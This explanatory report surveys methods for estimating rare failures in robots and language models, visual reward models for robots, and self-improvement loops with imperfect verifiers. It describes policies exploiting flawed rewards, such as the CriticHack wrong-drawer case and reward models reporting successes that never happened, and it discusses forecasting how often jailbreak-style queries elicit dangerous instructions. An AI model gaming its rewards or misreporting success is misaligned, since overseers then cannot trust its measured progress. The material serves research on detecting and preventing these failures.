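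However, this margin covers only the falls on ice. The other 5,000 trips contained no falls, but by the rule of three, the rate on dry steps could still be as high as 600 per million, thirty times the estimate for ice. If the robot also trips over garden hoses, which the engineers forgot, the estimate can be precise and far too low. Importance sampling reduces the number of trips needed only to the extent that engineers know or can discover which conditions cause failures. The 2% is also accurate only if the simulator reproduces ice well enough.

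With language models, a program can search for the hard cases. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined the general problem, called low-probability estimation, and tested methods on very small models with one, two or four layers. They generated several kinds of random text, such as Python code or English words, and estimated how often a model would give the highest probability to a particular next token. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running the models about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

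The importance sampling methods sample input tokens more often if they raise the target's score, then reweight the results. These methods beat ordinary sampling, but if they find no input that triggers the target, they give an estimate of zero even though the true probability is higher.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting is useful when a failure develops through recognisable stages. Suppose that in one simulated trip in 100 the robot comes within 10 centimetres of the edge of a step. One in 50 of those trips brings it within 2 centimetres, and one in 20 of those ends in a fall. The chance of a fall is the product:

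1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/100,000

To estimate it, engineers run 2,000 trips and save the state of the simulator in the roughly 20 that reach the 10-centimetre mark. They start 2,000 new runs from copies of those states, with new random gusts and wheel slips, and about 40 reach the 2-centimetre mark. Another 2,000 runs from there produce about 100 falls. If all 6,000 runs had started from the beginning of the trip, there would have been only a 6% chance of seeing even one fall. The error is still large, at least about 60% either way, because all the later runs derive from about 20 trips.

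The stages must also be ones that the robot passes through before it fails. If a loose step gives way while the robot is in the middle of it, the robot may fall without ever passing the 10-centimetre mark, and the method will discard that trip at the first stage.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts splitting to language models. A model's output doesn't show how close it came to producing the target token, so the method measures how close that token was to being the top choice. It starts with many examples of the model's internal activity, discards those furthest from the target, and copies the rest. It then alters the copies slightly, keeping them similar to the activity that ordinary text produces, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold for closeness to the target. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive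 each round. This method doesn't need to search for text that triggers the failure, but it relies on a fitted description of ordinary internal activity. If that description is wrong for extreme activity, the estimate will be wrong too.

### Extrapolating the tail

A third approach measures how close each test case came to failing and uses the pattern among the worst cases to predict rarer ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how a language model would behave over many more queries than they had tested.

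A model's replies vary, so a query that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, even if the model would almost never write it. The method then has four steps:

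1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, say 1,000 of them.
2. Convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

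The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It implies that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is three-quarters:

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
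| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly find no failures. But among 100,000 queries, there is probably one that would produce a failure about once in 2,400 attempts, and an attacker can easily make that many attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the value for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts for the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 were that close 86% of the time.

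A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such an estimate is still useful when the alternative is a test that found no failures and gives no estimate. The average error was larger, about a factor of 50, so the forecasts outside that margin must often have been far off. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error. The method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst.

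Using only ten queries also makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are sampled, and a small sample may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. A pattern can also hold throughout the data and fail just beyond it, as with the AI weather models' errors on record-breaking heat.

### Which estimate is best depends on the cost of error

Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from a model's internal activity. They split the activity from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 runs into about 4 billion artificial ones. This method never needs an input that triggers the failure, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be. It was less accurate than importance sampling under both penalties they used to score the estimates.

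For a true probability p and an estimate q, their main penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often gives zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before calculating the loss. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice.

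Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. With similar penalties for both errors, their splitting method did better than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer one. With a much larger penalty for underestimates, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer extrapolation despite its greater bias.

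These comparisons still require the true probabilities, which researchers can get only by running small models billions of times on simple random text. The true probabilities aren't available for a large model talking to real users, so choosing a method for that setting partly means trusting that its errors will be similar to those measured on the small models.

### A precise rate for the wrong conditions

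All of these methods estimate how often failures occur in an assumed mix of situations. The estimate of 20 falls per million deliveries assumes ice on one trip in 1,000. If the company expands to a city where one trip in 20 is icy, the rate there becomes about 1,000 per million, fifty times the original estimate, which had a margin of error of only 20%.

Engineers who know the share of icy trips in the new city can reweight the old simulations, giving each fall on ice a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.002. But if the new city's ice lies under fresh snow, the share of icy trips on which the robot falls may differ from 2%, and reweighting can't correct for that.

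Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. This was true in their experiments because the same program generated both sets. They suggest that data from a trial release could reduce the mismatch between test and real queries, but this would not help when users' behaviour changes later. Their forecasts also don't cover attackers who adapt their requests to the model's earlier replies.

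Deliberate attacks are the most extreme case. Wu and Hilton warn that jailbreaks can make very rare inputs much more common. If one random text in a billion triggers a harmful reply, ordinary users may never send such a text, but an attacker who finds one can send it every time. A low failure rate on random text therefore doesn't limit the failure rate under attack.

Separate failure rates for each kind of situation stay useful for longer than one overall rate. If a company publishes its robot's failure rates on icy and dry steps, a buyer in Oslo can weight them by how often the robot will use each kind of step there. The buyer can't do this with only the overall rate of 20 per million.

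## Why is it hard to score a robot's success?

Counting a robot's failures requires a way to recognise them. This can be easy with software, because a programmer can write a test that compares the code's output with the right answer, and a computer can repeat the test thousands of times from exactly the same starting point. There is no such test for whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf. The robot's sensors record its joint angles and camera images, but none of them directly measures whether the cup is on the right shelf and will stay there. A person or a model has to infer that from the images, and the gripper may hide the cup at the key moment.

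Each attempt takes minutes, and afterwards someone has to reset the scene, for example by putting a cup back. Two attempts from what looks like the same starting position can also end differently because the cup slipped by a millimetre. *X2Real* (2026), which presents a simulated benchmark, lists sensor noise, contact forces, control delays and hardware quirks among the effects in real tests. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adds that camera angles, table heights, instruction wordings and object positions combine into far too many situations to test, and that the people who run the tests can be biased.

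Engineers need about 200 attempts with each version of a policy, the program that chooses the robot's movements, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 90%. At five minutes per attempt, including the reset, that takes 33 hours. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 95% to 97%, they need about 1,500 attempts with each version, or 250 hours. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because a good signal takes so long to get once models are doing fairly well. Engineers can't rely on training statistics instead. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports that a policy's loss, its error on recorded data, doesn't indicate whether it will succeed.

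### From a video to a score

Visual reward models can replace the person who watches. Most are vision-language models that researchers have trained further on videos of robots. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a simple one that works in four steps:

1. Take ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other camera.
2. Give them to the model with the instruction, and ask whether the robot had completed it by the end.
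3. Read the numbers z₁ and z₀ that the model assigns to the answers "true" and "false".
4. Convert them into a probability of success, e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₀/T)).

Chen set T to 0.9 using separate labelled videos, so that the probabilities would match actual success rates. With this T, if z₁ is 2 higher than z₀, the probability of success is 90%.

Other models measure progress. The models in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) score a complete attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The model in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes what has changed at each step, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. Progress scores are useful in reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries many actions and learns to repeat those that score well. With progress scores, a robot that never succeeds by chance can still learn from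 getting closer. In the *RoboReward* simulations, policies learned faster from a model's progress scores than from its yes-or-no verdicts.

Reward models need examples of failure, but most recorded robot demonstrations are successful. RoboReward therefore turned successes into failures by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. It also cut videos short to create unfinished attempts. Without these artificial failures in the training data, the average error of its smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. However, many of the test's failures were made the same way. On attempts by real policies, which included natural failures, training on the artificial ones made almost no difference.

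### Accuracy on unfamiliar robots

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested 22 models, the newest from late 2025, on 2,831 videos of 14 types of robot. Their larger model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. But errors varied widely between collections of videos. GPT-5's error was 0.28 points on one collection and 1.37 on another, and their larger model's error reached 1.39 on a two-armed robot.

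RoboJev, from October 2026, shows a similar drop. Chen tested it on 268 attempts by a familiar type of robot and 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups absent from its robot training data. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Model | Familiar robot | Unfamiliar laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The same model before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |
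| GPT-6.1 Sol, with only four frames | 92.8% | 79.1% |

Robot training added 7 points in the familiar setting and nothing in the unfamiliar ones. RoboJev's average calibration error also rose from 3 points to 15, and in the new laboratories it often underestimated the probability of success. If its sensitivity and specificity there were both 78.2%, a real 10-point improvement in a robot's success rate would raise the measured rate by only 5.6 points.

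Some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen also collected 200 clips from public datasets, and the person who labelled them couldn't tell in 65 cases. RoboJev was right about 93.3% of the other 135, but that figure leaves out the third of the clips that were hardest to judge. Cost is a much smaller problem, since RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second to score an attempt, and scoring 1,000 attempts costs roughly 19 cents in computing.

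### Exploited and uninformative rewards

A robot told to wipe up a stain may sweep a rag across the table and stop while the stain is still there. Liang and colleagues built their benchmark around attempts like this, which look like progress but don't achieve their purpose. The best models' final scores were good enough to identify the more complete attempts, but scores given during an attempt were less reliable. General-purpose models often registered a dropped object, but were barely more likely than usual to lower the score when the robot put an object in the wrong place. A common test of progress models checks whether their scores rise steadily during successful videos. It doesn't detect this weakness, since a formula that uses only the elapsed time gets a perfect result.

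Such errors become more serious when a robot learns from the scores, because it can discover and repeat whatever earns undeserved credit. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish two ways training can fail. If predicted success is high and true success is low, the robot has exploited the reward. If both are low, the reward was probably too flat or noisy to guide learning.

They tested this on 40 tasks, in which robots started with random movements and learned only from a model's scores. With SOLE-R1, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5. Most failures with GPT-5 were exploited rewards, while most with SOLE-R1 were uninformative ones. The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand across all the methods, so these percentages are rough:

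| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a brief event, such as a latch releasing | 34% | 14% |
| Uncertainty about an object that was partly out of view | 29% | 11% |
| Giving credit because the scene looked close to the goal | 15% | 18% |
| Reporting a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% |
| Other | 13% | 15% |

Robots exploited SOLE-R1 more when the researchers trained it without realistic failed attempts. Removing the written reasoning from its training data made its scores less informative.

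An exploited reward is harder to notice than an uninformative one, because the training curve rises as if the robot were succeeding instead of staying flat. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to judge when it had succeeded. The model often labeled the attempt a success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

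Their remedy uses a second model to rewrite the instruction until the verdicts match a few labelled demonstrations. They score each new version by specificity + 0.01 × sensitivity, so avoiding false positives counts a hundred times as much as avoiding false negatives. The search can therefore get stuck on an instruction that makes the first model reject everything, which scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01 but gives the robot nothing to learn from. To reduce this risk, the researchers repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result.

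### Training that opens the wrong drawer

More accurate reward models do usually train better robots. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and the resulting policy's performance in simulation. They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with these success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 5% | 10% |
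| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance, but RoboReward clearly improved on the original policy.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can increasingly act on the wrong object during training even when its reward model passes two checks that engineers might rely on. The model separates successes from failures, and the robot's success rate rises during training. In the main experiment, the robot is told to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator records both drawers' positions, so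 the ground truth doesn't depend on a camera.

The original policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers trained copies of it with different rewards, using about 5,000 attempts per run. One reward was the success probability from Robometer, a reward model that scored eight frames of each attempt. Another was the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested each policy from the same 512 starting conditions.

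| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Training with Robometer's reward raised the robot's success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the second change. Both rates rose in all five Robometer training runs. Training on true completion raised success at least as much, and its 1.6-point rise in wrong-drawer attempts is well within the margin of error. The task and training method were the same, so the reward caused the difference.

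The problem also appeared on a real robot arm, where Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies without further training, for 120 attempts per reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the original policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain.

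### What the overall accuracy hid

Robometer seemed accurate before training, with an AUROC of 0.850 for telling successes from failures on the original policy's 512 attempts. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, its AUROC was only 0.539, close to guessing.

The overall AUROC is a weighted average over the kinds of failure:

overall AUROC = λ × AUROC against wrong-object failures + (1 − λ) × AUROC against other failures

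Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. There were 424 failures, of which 72 were of this kind and 352 were other failures, mostly attempts that made little progress. So λ is 72/424, or 0.17, and Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Easy failures have almost five times the weight of the difficult wrong-object failures in the overall AUROC. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. If it had ranked them all below the successes, it would have been 0.93. In a second study with a different starting policy, Robometer usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372, yet its overall AUROC was 0.813. This resembles the spectrum effect in medical tests.

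Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It apparently identified the task as opening a drawer, but not which drawer to open.

### Why the wrong outcome grows

Training methods often limit how far a new policy π can move from the original policy π₀. A standard way to describe this is to choose the policy that maximises

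average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities of different attempts have changed. A large β keeps the new policy close to the original. The best solution gives each possible attempt τ, with score r(τ), the probability

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies the frequency of each attempt by the exponential of its scaled score, then divides everything by the average multiplier. Outcomes with an above-average multiplier become more common.

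Robometer's average scores for the original policy illustrate this effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every attempt in a group has that group's average score and β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Multiplier, e^(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.4% |

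The average multiplier is 2.08, so successes and wrong-object failures both make up a larger share of attempts, and the other failures a smaller one. Opening the wrong drawer can become more common even if it scores no higher than opening the right one, because it only has to outscore the attempts it can replace, most of which achieve very little.

Individual attempts fit this account. In the second study, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after Robometer training. Of the attempts that were originally failures other than wrong-object failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. The formula is still an approximation, because real training also creates behaviour that the original policy never showed.

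Stronger optimisation can eventually reduce success as well. As β shrinks, the highest-scoring attempts dominate. In the second study, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures. In a simpler training setup, where the policy could concentrate on a few high-scoring behaviours, wrong-object failures came to dominate and success fell. Stopping earlier or using a larger β only slows the growth in these failures.

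### A check before training and a repair

The formula needs only the original policy's attempts, so engineers can use it to check a reward before training:

1. Run the original policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

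In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the average across all attempts. Robometer gave wrong-object failures 0.61 against an overall average of 0.32, which is a clear warning even though successes scored slightly higher, at 0.64.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. The competition was different here because the original policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the correct cube. Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer training would increase the error in only one of three arrangements, the one where wrong stacks scored higher than correct ones (0.67 against 0.55). Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

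The check predicted correctly in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while one training run takes about 5,000. If there is no simulator, a person can label the attempts from video. But the evidence covers only two tasks, and the check can find only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

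Luo and colleagues also propose a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the program copies the simulator's state and returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. It then renders the images again and scores them with the same reward model. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. In the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

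Training with these re-rendered images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts instead of 24.2%. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had increased the error, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any unnamed object moves, failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged other drawers. The repaired reward needs a simulator that can move objects back and render the scene again, so it doesn't work on ordinary video of a robot learning in a real kitchen. But a policy can train with it in simulation and then move to a real robot, as these policies did.

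### Shared test sites and simulators

Developers can share the work of running real trials, as in two projects that Liang and colleagues describe. RoboArena ranks policies by having people compare two at a time without knowing which is which. It uses a single type of robot setup, so its results may not apply to others. RoboChallenge runs submitted policies on standard tasks with several one-armed and two-armed robots, and grades each attempt against written criteria. Both provide real-world evidence, but the trials are still slow. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* proposes reducing the number of trials by using the results so far to choose the most informative conditions to test next.

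A physics simulator can reset a scene instantly and record where every object is, but its images and contact forces differ from real ones. *Contact-Anchored Policies* warns that even small differences can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score.

Another approach is to test a policy in a learned video simulator, a model trained on robot videos to predict what the robot's cameras will record after each movement. Starting from a real image, the policy chooses an action, the simulator generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. A person or another model then judges whether the generated video shows success.

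Five projects from 2026 compared such simulators with real results: *RoboWorld*, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, *ProWorld*, *Physical Canvas* and *PlayWorld*. They measured the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Project | Real-world comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | RoboArena's ranking of eight policies | 0.989 |
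| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies, 90 attempts each | 0.983 |
| *ProWorld* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.95 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.885 (average of the tasks) |
| *PlayWorld* | Various policies, 20 real attempts each | 0.877 |

RoboWorld reproduced RoboArena's tests for eight policies in 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which would cost about $270 at the rental price in Chen's paper.

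These correlations are less impressive than they look. If three policies really succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time and a simulator reports 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every estimate is 20 points too high. A high correlation is also easier to get with only a few policies of very different quality. Such a result doesn't show that the simulator could tell an 80% policy from an 85% one, the kind of comparison developers need when choosing between two versions. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes the predicted success rates as useful for ranking policies, even though they don't always match the real ones.

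The errors also tend to make robots look better than they are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both simulators it tested made tasks easier than they are in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in its simulator than on real robots. The second result comes from starting positions like those in the simulator's training data, so the gap could be larger in unfamiliar scenes.

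Simulators can overestimate a robot's success partly because they learn mostly from successful attempts, so they may generate a successful grasp where the real gripper would have missed. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested an earlier simulator, which estimated a success rate of about 18% for policies whose true rate was 10%. Further training to make the generated video follow the robot's actual movements reduced the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1. The true rates came from a physics simulator, so the error against real robots may differ.

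The judge of the generated video can also make mistakes. RoboWorld used GPT-4o as its judge, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used GPT-5. Such a model may score a video as a success when the gripper holds the wrong object, whether the video is real or generated.

Developers could use prediction-powered inference to combine a few real attempts with many simulated ones, just as it can combine a few human labels with many verdicts from an AI judge. How much robot time this saves depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual attempts, which a correlation between the average scores of six or eight policies doesn't measure.

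## How does unreliable feedback limit self-improvement?

A robot that trains on a flawed reward can learn to open the wrong drawer more often. Language models that learn from automatic verdicts on their own work face the same risk. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a repeated process in which a model becomes more capable without continuous human supervision. Developers want this because expert labels are expensive, and because people may not be able to judge work that is better than their own. The basic loop has four steps:

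1. The model makes several attempts at each problem.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each attempt. The verifier can be a proof checker, a set of software tests, an AI judge or the model itself.
3. Developers train the model on the accepted attempts, or reward it for them.
4. The updated model makes new attempts, and the loop repeats.

Only the second step distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so the loop depends on the verifier's accuracy.

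### Why selection is least reliable on hard problems

Let s be the share of attempts that are right, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = s × a / [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

For a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts that are right | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
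|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 69% |
| 2% | 10% | 16% |
| 2% | 30% | 6% |

In 1,000 attempts at the harder problems, only 20 are right. The verifier accepts 18 of those, along with 98 of the 980 wrong answers. If mistakes on these problems are also harder to detect, it might accept 294 wrong answers instead, and its feedback would then be worst on the problems where the model most needs to improve.

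Even so, 6% is three times the original 2%. Each round of selection multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, which is 3 in the last row. If the model learned to reproduce the accepted answers exactly and the verifier's error rates never changed, its accuracy would rise from 2% to 6%, 16%, 36%, 62% and 83% over five rounds.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion about GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, measures how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average, and makes the better-scoring answers more likely. After this adjustment, the average reward of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by

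(a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a is greater than b, right answers become more common. If the two are equal, the model drifts, and if b is greater, it gets worse. (The difference a − b equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the scale on which Fiedler scored AI judges.) The researchers checked this by training a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted verdicts. Its accuracy on new problems rose when a − b was positive and fell when it was negative.

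According to this theory, a noisy verifier slows learning without lowering the accuracy that the model eventually reaches. By Rad and colleagues' formula, accuracy at first improves about 49 times as slowly in the second row of the table as in the first, and about 94 times as slowly in the third. Much of this slowdown occurs because right answers are rare, and if the model never solves a problem, the loop has no right answers to reinforce. Even with a perfect verifier, learning would start 23 times as slowly on the harder problems.

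### Random errors and repeated errors

The calculation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to fool the verifier. Suppose instead that 30% of the wrong answers contain the same convincing mistake, and that the verifier accepts all of these and rejects the other wrong answers. It still accepts 30% of wrong answers, so 6% of the accepted answers are right after the first round. But every remaining wrong answer now contains the convincing mistake. The verifier accepts all of those and only 90% of the right ones, so accuracy falls to 5.2% in the second round and 4.7% in the third. The verifier hasn't changed, but most of the model's answers now contain the mistake it fails to catch.

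*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reconciles findings that seem to conflict by distinguishing random errors from errors that correlate with the model's own mistakes. Studies such as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which tests noisy verifiers mainly on programming tasks, support the view that models can learn despite random errors. Studies that found serious damage used wrong labels of the second kind. The review therefore recommends that researchers report a verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training.

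Random errors in feedback can still do lasting harm. According to the review, training with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model settles at a point that depends on a − b. Longer training does not necessarily close the remaining gap.

Models also differ in how many wrong labels they tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), corrupting up to 30% of the labels made little difference in most settings. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse at 50%. On mathematics, Llama learned the wrong labels almost as fast as the right ones, so its rising training score would have given a developer little sign that anything was wrong.

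### The generation-verification gap

A model can serve as its own verifier if it recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a measure of how much this helps. Let f(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to question x, and let u(x, y) be the verifier's score for that answer. A function w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. Selection produces a new distribution of answers:

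f′(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) × w(u(x, y))

The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

gap = accuracy of f′ − accuracy of f

The gaps for the table's three rows are 49, 14 and 4 percentage points. Song and colleagues also divide each gap by the room for improvement, which gives relative gaps of 62%, 14% and 4%.

They measured the gap in several families of open models by sampling 128 answers to each question and having the model judge each one. On mathematics, the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the model, at least for the more stable methods of asking for a judgment. In the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with nearly all of these methods, so training on their own judgments would have had no effect or made them worse.

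Some tasks had no gap even for large models. On trivia questions, Qwen2 72B was right 41% of the time, and selecting among its answers raised its accuracy by less than one point. This makes sense because checking who wrote a book requires the same knowledge as naming the author. On small sudoku puzzles, selection helped only the largest models. It raised Qwen2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. A sudoku solution is easy to check in principle, but the model must be able to apply the rules.

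The gap also shrinks as the loop improves the model. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics with models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the gap was almost zero after two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied. Later versions were more accurate on a single try but solved fewer problems than the original when allowed many tries. The researchers suggest that the models rejected some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

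### Recognising facts before recalling them

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a clear gap between recognising facts and producing them, which seems to contradict the trivia result. They trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer before they lost the ability to recognise it.

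Leading models show a similar pattern. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. If those rates applied to its own answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise its accuracy from about 50% to 87%.

However, the researchers supplied the incorrect scores. A model already rates its own wrong answers as likely, so they are probably harder for it to reject. Song and colleagues tested models on their own answers, which may explain much of the disagreement. The mix of facts also matters. Davidson and colleagues found that models had little of either ability on very obscure facts and high accuracy in both on well-known ones, with the gap appearing on facts in between. They didn't test self-improvement itself.

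Their experiments also suggest that models can be unreliable at checking facts that have changed. After training on a new answer, the models gave that answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Using such a model to select training data could let outdated answers back in.

### How much true labels add

Comparing a model's own verdicts with true labels shows how much a self-improvement loop loses through bad feedback. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

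Google's Gemma 3 4B initially solved 31.0% of puzzles with two to eight people. In each training stage, it judged its own answers several times, discarded those on which its verdicts were too divided, and learned to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. The first stage used puzzles with two or three people and the second used puzzles with four or five. The researchers also replaced the model's verdicts with true labels in one stage or both:

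| Verdicts in the easier stage | Verdicts in the harder stage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | 44.8% |
| True labels | Model's own | 48.0% |
| Model's own | True labels | 53.3% |
| True labels | True labels | 53.3% |

Training with true labels on the harder puzzles and the model's own verdicts on the easier ones worked as well as training with true labels on both, as expected from the selection arithmetic. This suggests that developers who can get only a few expert labels should use them on hard problems.

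Gemma 3 12B improved from 47.5% to 52.8% by criticising and revising its own answers, close to the 53.6% it reached after one round of training with true labels. The smaller Gemma 3 1B gained at most 0.6 points from its own verdicts, and some versions of the method made it worse.

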